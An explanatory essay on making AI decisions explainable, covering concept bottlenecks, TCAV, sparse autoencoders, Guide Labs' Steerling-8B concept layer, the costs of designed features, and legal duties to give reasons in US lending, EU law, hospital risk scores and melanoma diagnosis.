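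They also considered it an advantage that their units gave the same answer for nearly every photograph of a species. Saralajew and colleagues treated such consistency as a warning sign in their audit, because a network can achieve it by recognising the species first. A unit that is always on for wrens may indicate little more than that the bird is a wren.

Koh and colleagues' arthritis model is an exception to the pattern. It used ten concepts that radiologists had named in advance, and it was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. Those ten concepts describe most of what a radiologist looks for when grading a knee, whereas a list of 112 attributes leaves out much of what distinguishes one bird from another. Whether naming concepts first reduces accuracy probably depends mainly on how completely the list covers the task.

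In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, every method became more accurate as each decision drew on more concepts. People in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to keep explanations readable, even when the full list of concepts is excellent.

### When features repay their cost

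Whether any of these prices is reasonable depends on what mistakes cost and how many of them the explanations help people catch. A simple break-even rule is

years to repay = acquisition cost ÷ (cost of an error × (extra errors caught − extra errors made) − yearly upkeep)

"Extra errors caught" are mistakes that reviewers notice and correct because of the explanations. "Extra errors made" are mistakes the system makes because it has to use the designed features. If the amount in the outer brackets is zero or negative, the features never repay their cost.

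As a hypothetical example, suppose each error costs a company $2,000. Designed features cost $150,000 to acquire, and each year they help reviewers catch 100 more errors but cause 60 new ones. The net saving is 40 × $2,000 = $80,000 a year, so the features repay their cost in about 1.9 years if they need no maintenance. With upkeep of $30,000 a year, they would take three years.

If the features instead cause 120 more errors a year, the company loses $40,000 a year and never recovers its money, even if a machine labels everything for free. The difference between 60 and 120 errors is 0.3% of its decisions, much smaller than most accuracy gaps between bottlenecks and ordinary networks. In this example, the features can pay for themselves only if they lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

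The number of errors caught is probably the hardest figure to estimate. Most of the experiments on explanations measured how well people could describe or predict a system, not how many of its mistakes they corrected. A company could estimate the number by starting with a small set of features and having reviewers handle similar cases with and without the explanations, before it pays for the rest of the features.

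## Naming the features a network has learned

A company could avoid much of the cost of designed features if it could find usable ones in a network it had already trained. Finding them would also undermine Lin and colleagues' first premise, that explanations without meaningful features must be visualizations over low-level input. To look for such features, people can either choose a concept and test whether the network responds to it, or use an algorithm to find what the network responds to and then name the results.

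### Starting from a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test whether stripes matter when a trained network recognises zebras. The user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one inner layer as a list of numbers for each photograph. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the lists for striped things from the random ones. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is called a *concept activation vector*.

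The next step is to check whether moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". For a photograph x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the list of activations for x, h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score, and v is the concept activation vector. Suppose the layer has only two units. The zebra score rises at a rate of 2 as the first unit's activation increases, and falls at a rate of 1 as the second's does. If v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so more "striped" activations would raise the zebra score. The final result, called the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

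A set of random photographs also produces a vector, which may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for contrast. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected "dotted" despite its high score for zebras.

Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept, taken from a search engine, to find that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried when a network recognised dumbbells, and that "female" was highly relevant to "apron". Nobody had designed features for these networks or labelled their training photographs with these concepts, yet the findings are expressed in words. Premise 1 is therefore false as worded, at least for explanations of how a network treats a whole class of photographs.

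Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV scores with saliency maps in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

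This comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because nobody tested whether people could interpret its scores. TCAV also needs someone to suggest the right concept, and here the researchers already knew to test captions.

The vector can also reflect whatever else the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the pictures of CEOs contained many suits. If a network's decision depended on this vector, it would be misleading to say that the network had used the concept "CEO".

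### Starting from the network

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without anyone choosing concepts first. Researchers use one because a network's own units often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network has learned more features than it has units. The autoencoder takes the activations of one layer, a, rewrites them as the activations of a larger set of new units, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

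h = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + c)

â = W₂h + b

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b and c are lists of adjustments, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which switches those units off. Training chooses all the weights and adjustments to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the new units. For example, suppose one way of rewriting a list has a reconstruction error of 0.5 and a total activity of 6, while another has an error of only 0.1 but a total activity of 20. If λ is 0.05, the penalties are 0.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.8 and 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.1, so training pushes towards the first version, which is less accurate but has less activity. The formula doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that if only a few units are active at a time, each will correspond to something a person can recognise.

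*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes how to turn such units into a concept bottleneck. One of the concepts it found in pictures of skin lesions is "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Such a concept goes through five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations of a trained network. The researchers discard units that are almost never active, as long as this hardly affects the network's predictions.
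2. GPT-4.1, a model that can process both text and images, receives the ten pictures that activate a unit most, with the relevant regions highlighted. It also receives ten that don't activate the unit, half of them chosen for their similarity to the first ten. It then proposes a name for what distinguishes the two sets.
3. A program merges units whose names mean almost the same thing.
4. GPT-4.1 examines about 1,000 pictures for each concept and records whether the concept is present. About half of them activate the original unit.
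5. A new layer learns to predict the concepts from these labels, and a classifier learns to make the diagnosis from the layer's scores.

In one case, the finished model wrongly detected blue-gray nests and diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

Although the autoencoder already has a unit for each concept, the paper includes the last two steps because a name "is only a hypothesis" about what a unit does. Training a new layer on labels for the name should make the layer's scores fit the name better. But the explanations then describe the new model, which may not work like the original network.

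To keep explanations short, the researchers adjusted each bottleneck so that an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the contributions to a class's score. They compared the adjusted bottlenecks with the original networks and with bottlenecks whose concepts came from a language model.

| Pictures | Original network | Bottleneck from discovered units | Best bottleneck with proposed concepts |
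|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Discovered units gave better results than proposed concepts on all three datasets, though they did not match the original network. Some proposed concepts for skin lesions, such as "warm to the touch", were useless for pictures. Naming and labelling the discovered concepts cost about $0.16 each, or roughly $424 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

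These accuracies do not show that the names are right. When the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy was lower for explanations with about three to five concepts but similar for those with ten or more. They attribute this to leakage.

### Where the names go wrong

A name based on a unit's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. In the method above, GPT-4.1 names a unit from only ten pictures that activate it. It later labels about 1,000 pictures, but those that activate the unit also come from its strongest activations, unless the unit is active on too few pictures to allow a choice. If a unit responded strongly to blue-gray nests and weakly to dark hairs, this procedure might never reveal the response to hairs. The new concept layer reduces the problem because its scores come from the labels. A bottleneck that uses the autoencoder's units directly,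 as AnyBottle does, lacks this protection.

The naming procedure can also introduce errors. Some names for features of ordinary moles referred to skin tone, which made little sense as evidence. The researchers suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole slightly altered the pictures, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

It is also difficult to decide how many features there are. The merging step is necessary because several units can represent what people would call one concept, but merging too readily would combine concepts that a doctor needs to keep apart. Even with a perfect merging rule, the count would depend on which units the autoencoder happened to find.

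Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a more serious criticism of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. They also found that random versions matched fully trained ones on two common kinds of test, one of how well a few units can detect a concept and the other of what happens when researchers edit the units.

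These findings make it hard to regard one autoencoder's list as *the* features of a network, though they don't show that every feature on the list is meaningless. Two lists could describe the same activations in different but equally useful ways, and tests that random versions pass may be too easy. A list that changes with the random starting point is a much bigger problem for a claim about how the original network reached its decision than for a bottleneck built from the units. For the bottleneck, it may be enough that people understand the concepts and that the final classifier uses them.

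Discovered features have an advantage over any designed list because they may include ideas that people don't yet have. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. These concepts became meaningful features after experts learned them.

### A concept layer in a language model

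Designers can list most of the features that matter in a knee X-ray, but no team could write a complete list by hand for a language model, which has to answer questions about subjects as different as medicine, leases and poetry. Guide Labs, which develops interpretable language models, combined a large machine-generated list of features with other features that its model learns during training.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the result in February, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It produces text by filling in masked tokens, which are words or parts of words, several at a time. Just before the step that scores each possible token, a concept layer rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of three parts:

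internal numbers = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

About 33,000 known concepts had names before training began, and about 100,000 discovered concepts were still unnamed at that point. Each concept has a direction, a list of numbers that the layer adds in proportion to the concept's activation. The final step is linear, so the score for a token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus the contribution of the remainder. For example, if the direction for "Risk and Danger" would add 2 to the score for "diversify" at an activation of 1, it adds 1 at an activation of 0.5.

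This makes the explanation sound in Lin and colleagues' sense, but does not guarantee that the concepts have the right names.

Guide Labs used a largely automated process to produce the known concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages from documents, which produced 14 million distinct tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, and the same language model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 clusters, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text, about 11 billion passages in all.

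Nine annotators checked a small sample of the concepts. For each one, they read a list of words that were unusually common in passages with that concept, without seeing its name. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they did not. The rest were borderline. In a second test with 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names belonging to similar concepts.

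The annotators' ratings show that the machine wrote good names for lists of words, but they don't show whether the corresponding parts of Steerling represent those concepts. Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a passage containing a concept scores higher than one without it about 96% of the time. An automated process produced the training labels. If it also produced the test labels, the figure partly measures how well Steerling imitates the model that did the labeling.

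### The claim of a fixed cost

Guide Labs claims that the concept layer reduces a model's performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with the model's size. To test this, its researchers trained two types of language model, each with and without the layer, using different amounts of computing power. They then fitted curves to show how quickly each type's prediction error fell as computing power increased.

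As models grew, errors fell slightly faster in those with the concept layer than in those without it, which suggests that the layer adds less error in larger models. Guide Labs warns that this trend is probably exaggerated. The list of concepts stayed the same size, so it took up a much larger share of the smallest models and put them at a disadvantage that faded as they grew. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling.

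The largest models in this comparison used about a 250th of the computing power that went into Steerling. Steerling's prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the best-fitting curve predicted. The forecast was fairly good for such a large gap, but it does not show how well a model of the same size would have performed without the layer.

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six older open models of similar size. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the other models averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which may explain some of the gap. They also differed in architecture and training data, so the effect of Steerling's concept layer is hard to isolate. All these results come from Guide Labs, which developed Steerling and has an obvious interest in showing that interpretability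 reduces performance only slightly.

### Do the labels drive the output?

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous writer objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions. The writer calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. They ask for expert opinions and report no experiment.

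The simplest form of the objection doesn't apply to Steerling, because its named concepts contribute directly to the score for each token. Removing one changes the score by exactly the amount it contributed. The objection is stronger if it is about how much the named concepts contribute, or whether their names describe everything they encode. Guide Labs itself gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

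The published figures do not show how much of the output depends on named concepts. Guide Labs reports in its release post that the concept layer makes over 84% of the contribution to each token, but this includes discovered concepts as well as known ones. In the final model, up to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to a token, so as many as four out of five may have had no name when training began.

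Removing the remainder from the finished model only slightly changed its scores on several benchmarks, which suggests that the concepts account for most of its performance. But the smaller models that Guide Labs trained without a remainder performed worse, so Guide Labs kept the remainder in Steerling.

Guide Labs also tested whether people can use the concepts to control what Steerling writes. Its researchers pushed the model's internal numbers toward a chosen concept, then had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They compared this with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

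| Version of Steerling and method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training, using the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Before extra training, pushing the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After extra training, pushing the concept | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Pushing produced more of the concept than the prompt did, but the text was much worse, and the prompt did better on Guide Labs' combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the researchers pushed. Guide Labs then improved the results with extra training, part of which specifically rewarded the model for responding to these pushes. This shows that developers can train a model to produce text that matches a concept's label when the concept is pushed. It does not show that the concept was responsible when the model produced similar text without a push.

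A better test would start with text that Steerling wrote normally. Researchers could remove the named concepts with the largest contributions, let the model write the text again, and see whether the passage's meaning changed in the way the names suggest. Removing discovered concepts with equally large contributions would show whether the named ones were especially important.

Even concepts that pass such a test may not explain much. In one of Guide Labs' examples, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling recommends diversifying. The main concepts include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the answer's topic and how it addresses the reader, but an answer recommending the opposite could easily involve the same concepts. The layers that determined which concepts became active are as hard to interpret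 as any other language model's. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make the whole model understandable.

### The work left for people

Checking the names of so many features can still take a lot of work. Guide Labs' annotators examined words for 100 of the 33,732 known concepts, with about three people looking at each concept. Checking all the known concepts this way would take about 101,000 responses, or nearly 1,700 hours at one minute each. That is more than the estimated 1,500 hours for labelling every attribute in the bird photographs, and it doesn't include the 100,000 discovered concepts.

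The work is more manageable for a narrower task. The skin lesion bottleneck had only 73 concepts, all of which a dermatologist could review in an afternoon. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* says its method still needs people to check that the discovered units are interpretable and that the machine's labels are good.

Someone also has to decide whether a correctly named feature is a good reason for the network's prediction. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. They found that it gave considerable weight to a kind of aneurysm when identifying grade 1, although doctors associate this sign with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits this finding. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the sign less weight at grade 1. A concept activation vector can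 reveal such a problem but does not provide a way to correct it. In a concept bottleneck, a developer could reduce the weight directly, provided that the aneurysm score measured only aneurysms.

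## Decisions from records: lending, hospital records and the duty to give reasons

Naming features takes much less work when the input is a record whose fields already have names. A loan application lists income and length of employment, and a hospital database has columns for age and pulse. Someone still has to choose and combine the fields, but nobody has to label thousands of pictures first. Lenders have another reason to use named features, because the law often requires them to tell applicants why they were refused.

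### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit or takes another "adverse action", the notice must state the decision, identify the lender, and include a standard statement about the Act and the agency that enforces it. It must also either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

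The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot just state that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) compares telling someone that an algorithm refused their loan with telling a child "Because I said so". Both statements give a reason but no insight into how the decision was made.

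The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". There is no fixed number of reasons, though the Bureau considers more than four unlikely to help. The notice must name every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

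Regulation B therefore demands faithfulness more than meaningfulness. A factor can be a lawful reason without making sense to the applicant as a reason.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB states that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. Telling the applicant that the lender obtained a credit report doesn't satisfy it either. If overdue debts in the report led to the refusal, the notice must mention them.

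### From a score to reason codes

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. A *reason code* is a standard phrase attached to a factor, such as "length of employment", and the lender needs a rule for choosing which codes to print. The CFPB describes two acceptable rules. Under both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons. The average can cover either all applicants or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

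Suppose that an applicant called Elena scores 170 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 200. The figures are hypothetical.

| Factor | Elena's points | Average for those who just pass | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 50 | 15 | 70 | 35 |
| Length of employment | 25 | 38 | 13 | 42 | 17 |
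| Age of oldest account | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Income | 60 | 34 | −26 | 40 | −20 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 252 | 82 |

If the lender prints three reasons, both rules select card balances and missed payments, but the third reason is length of employment under the first rule and age of oldest account under the second. Under either rule, the shortfalls add up exactly to the difference in total score, so both explanations are sound in Lin and colleagues' sense. The explanations differ because the rules use different baselines, which was also an issue with integrated gradients. The regulation allows either rule, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results.

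Neither version tells Elena how to get a loan. If the scorecard gives 60 points to anyone whose card balances are below 30% of their limits, paying her balances down below that level would raise her score to 210. The lender can calculate this easily, but Regulation B doesn't require it to tell her. Besold and Uckelman argue that a practical explanation must be relevant to the question, help the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. A bare list of factors does little to help her act, but Regulation B is stricter than they are about truth, because it requires an accurate description.

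### The same applicant and a learned embedding

Elena now applies to a second lender, whose network reads two years of her bank transactions. The network summarises them as an *embedding*, a list of 64 internal numbers that nobody has named, and her score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

The arithmetic for choosing reason codes still works. Suppose unit 57 is −1.5 for Elena and 0.5 on average for applicants who just pass, and its weight is 10. She loses 10 × 2 = 20 points, more than on any other unit, so the main reason for her refusal is "unit 57". The lender could instead print "transaction history", which she would understand, but that is probably too vague because the CFPB rejects the similar statement that a lender used a credit report.

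The lender could use integrated gradients to trace the 20 points back to individual transactions. This would work better than it does for pixels, because a line on a bank statement already has a date, an amount and a payee. But as with the goldfinch's wing, finding the location doesn't show what the network reacted to. If the line that contributes most is a wage payment on 9 March, the network could have reacted to the date, the amount or the employer.

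To find out, the lender could edit the statement so that Elena's wages arrive on the same day every month, then run the network again. If she regains most of the 20 points, "irregular pay dates" is a plausible reason. But someone has to think of testing pay dates first, and unit 57 may respond to something else in the next applicant's account. The lender needs a procedure that works for every refusal and fits within the 30 days.

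A cheaper option is to train a scorecard to imitate the network's decisions and print the scorecard's reasons in the notice, but this could easily make the notice false. The CFPB requires the reasons given for a scoring system's decision to relate only to factors the system actually scored. If the network never received Elena's length of employment, that cannot be a reason for its decision, however closely the scorecard imitates the network.

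The lender could instead calculate designed features from the transactions, such as the number of overdrafts in six months or the variation in pay dates, and base the score on those. Each feature needs a few lines of code and no labelling. The model might become less accurate, though if Rudin is right about structured data, the drop would often be small. The lender could measure the drop on past loans before choosing.

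Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. If the lender refuses an application on the network's score alone, it must give reasons based on the factors the network used. If the score falls in a grey area and a loan officer then refuses the application, the CFPB requires reasons from both stages. The officer's reasons are enough only if the applicant passed the scoring stage.

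Under Regulation B, a lender may use any learned representation, including embeddings, if it can state specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Designed features make those reasons much easier to state.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

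A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she *was* creditworthy. An expert appointed by that court recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, the intervals within which different data got the same value, and a list of other scores to check the calculation against.

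The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to understand from it which of her data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The firm must explain its system even if the system is complex. It may withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but it cannot withhold everything.

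The judgment also suggests that, in a case like this, a court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The first lender could tell Elena that she would have passed with card balances below 30% of her limits. The second lender could produce a similar statement by editing her transactions and rerunning the network, without naming unit 57.

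A lender that uses a network with a learned representation may therefore find the European standard easier to meet than the American one. It would still have to describe the procedure it applied, but it could choose which change to report. If either regular pay dates or a different address would have changed the result, the lender might tell Elena only about the pay dates, even though she might object strongly to the use of her address.

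The right can apply against the company that produces a score as well as the one that uses it. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that an earlier judgment treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision using a system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would matter most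 to Elena if a loan officer had made the final decision.

It is unclear when she could first use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for classifying and building high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the annex's uses, which include creditworthiness assessment, COBALT's example. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment did not change it, so on its face it has applied since August 2026.

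However, the postponed rules include those that classify a lending system as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts systems that were on the market before these rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If the relevant date for lending is December 2027, Elena probably has little she can enforce under Article 86 until then. She might have nothing to enforce afterwards if the lender keeps using an older system unchanged. A court could read these provisions differently.

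The GDPR right and Article 86 both concern what the person receives. They let developers decide how to build the model and do not require designed features.

### Hospital records: selected variables or everything

In hospitals, a high risk score may instead prompt a nurse or doctor to examine the patient, who can then be treated based on the findings. Traditional predictors use a short list of variables. The augmented Early Warning Score, for example, uses 28 factors to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It does this with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the factors into a probability.

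Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, gave networks almost everything in the record. Their data covered 216,221 stays at two US hospitals and included diagnoses, prescriptions, measurements and, at one hospital, free-text notes. They compared the networks with traditional scores and with logistic regressions that used many more variables than those scores. The table shows each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranked patients by risk, as a pair of figures, one for each hospital.

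| Outcome | Network | Fuller regression | Traditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Long stay | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.76, 0.74 |

The network produced roughly half as many false alarms as the traditional score for deaths. At the first hospital, staff would have to examine 7.4 patients to find one who would die, instead of 14.3. But most of the improvement in AUC came from using more of the record, since the fuller regression's AUC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the network's. That regression would not have been easy to explain either, because a weighted sum of very many variables rarely reduces to a few reasons.

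The network also saved labour. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of the effort in building a predictive model goes into preparing the data. They put each hospital's records into a common format but did not match codes between hospitals, a slow task that experts usually have to do for every new site. The 80% is a general estimate, not a measurement of the labour they saved, and they still trained separate models for each hospital.

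Their explanations were highlighted entries in the record. In the published example, a woman with metastatic breast cancer had been in hospital for 24 hours when the network estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from the traditional score. She died ten days later. The highlighted entries included her cancer, fluid and infection around her lungs, and her antibiotics.

A doctor can read these highlights easily because the raw input already consists of medical terms, but the highlights don't show what the network inferred from each entry. An antibiotic might matter because of the infection it treats, or because ordering it shows that her doctors were already worried. The highlights also came from models that Rajkomar and colleagues trained separately on each type of data, so they don't faithfully explain the combined prediction whose accuracy the table reports.

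Newer models learn from far more records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. The networks simulate a patient's future one event at a time. If 30 of 100 simulations include a readmission, the predicted risk is 30%. Across 78 tasks, the networks generally matched or outperformed models trained for each task, without extra training. The team included researchers from Epic, the company whose software holds the records.

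Predicting many things at once may be a bigger advantage than accuracy on any one of them. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) describes a network trained on the health histories of about 400,000 people in Britain, which predicted more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing single-disease models. A hospital that needs only one of those predictions would gain little from switching, but building and maintaining a thousand separate models with designed features would be impractical.

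Simulated futures also provide a kind of explanation, because they consist of named events. A doctor could see that most futures with a readmission began with an infection, but not why the network predicted an infection.

The case for learning from the full record is strongest when staff can check a warning themselves. A nurse alerted to a deteriorating patient can go to the bedside, so a hospital might reasonably accept vaguer reasons in return for fewer false alarms. The case is much weaker if the score decides which patients get the limited places on a programme to prevent readmissions. Nobody can check at the bedside whether a patient will return within 30 days, and a patient refused a place may want to dispute the decision. Rajkomar and colleagues' networks also outperformed the regression by only 0.01 to 0.02 for readmissions.

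## Decisions from images and signals: medicine, games and driving

Every entry in a hospital record has a name, but a photograph of a mole, a game screen and the view from a car's camera are only pixels. A system can explain its decisions about these images in terms of named features only if something extracts those features first. How much work this takes depends largely on whether people in the field already agree on what to look for.

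### Skin lesions

Dermatologists already share checklists for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole, or nevus. The best known is ABCDE, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. A single photograph can show the first three signs, but measuring diameter requires a scale, and judging change requires an earlier photograph.

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* describes a model that predicts concepts aligned with this list and bases its diagnosis on them. The model most often predicted uniform colour, well-defined borders and symmetry for nevi, and multiple colours, irregular borders and asymmetry for melanomas. In one published example, the symmetry prediction did not fit the diagnosis, which would give a doctor a reason to re-examine the picture.

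Although such checklists are available, most researchers have explained skin cancer diagnoses with images. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, of which 17 used image-based explanations and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave dermatologists both kinds of explanation at once. Each of the 76 participants diagnosed 16 pictures, half of them melanomas, after seeing a classifier's diagnosis. When they later diagnosed the same pictures again, the system also named the sign it was most confident about and marked a region of the picture.

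Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is less than half an extra correct answer per person. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the pictures a second time. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the studies they cite used radiology images. No group saw the marked regions without the named signs, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

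Explanations may help more when they are short. In an earlier experiment with 116 clinicians, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues found that explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). That system displayed every sign it predicted, including uncertain ones. The 2025 system displayed only one sign, but it was also more accurate, and its participants had fewer other tasks.

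In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, the explanations slightly increased the dermatologists' agreement with the classifier, from 85.5% to 87.4%. These figures don't show whether the additional agreement was with correct diagnoses or mistakes. The explanations also took effort to use. When dermatologists agreed with the classifier, their eyes stopped on an average of 14.2 points without an explanation and 16.7 with one. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7.

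Naming the signs did not clearly reduce the classifier's accuracy. It scored 86.5% on pictures from the same sources as its training data and 76.9% on pictures from another clinic, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for an ordinary network. But the classifier is not a strict concept bottleneck, because it has a separate output for the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues added this output so that the classifier could also learn from pictures in which dermatologists had not annotated the signs. An earlier version trained only on annotated pictures had generalised poorly.

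This arrangement reduces the labelling needed and protects accuracy. But as with other models that predict concepts alongside a decision, the signs it names may not be the reasons for its diagnosis, and correcting them would not change the diagnosis.

Some melanoma systems come with no such explanation. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* found that a combination of several models outperformed dermatologists, but did not evaluate explainability. Doctors could make diagnoses less accurate by overruling such a system too often, so an explanation would have to help them recognise its mistakes.

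### Scans and texture statistics

Radiologists have checklists of features for some tasks, such as the bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces that Koh and colleagues used to grade arthritis. For other tasks, engineers have described scans with texture statistics, which are designed features but may be no easier to understand than learned ones.

One such statistic, contrast, is the average squared difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels with brightness 1, 1, 2, 2, the differences are 0, 1 and 0, so the contrast is 1/3. In the row 1, 2, 1, 2, every difference has a size of 1, so the contrast is 1. Speckled patches have higher contrast than smooth ones, so the statistic can be used to tell them apart.

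However, radiologists do not look for a contrast of 1/3 when they examine a lung. The number also depends on how the software stores the picture. If the software doubles every brightness value, the first row becomes 2, 2, 4, 4 and its contrast rises to 4/3, although the tissue is the same.

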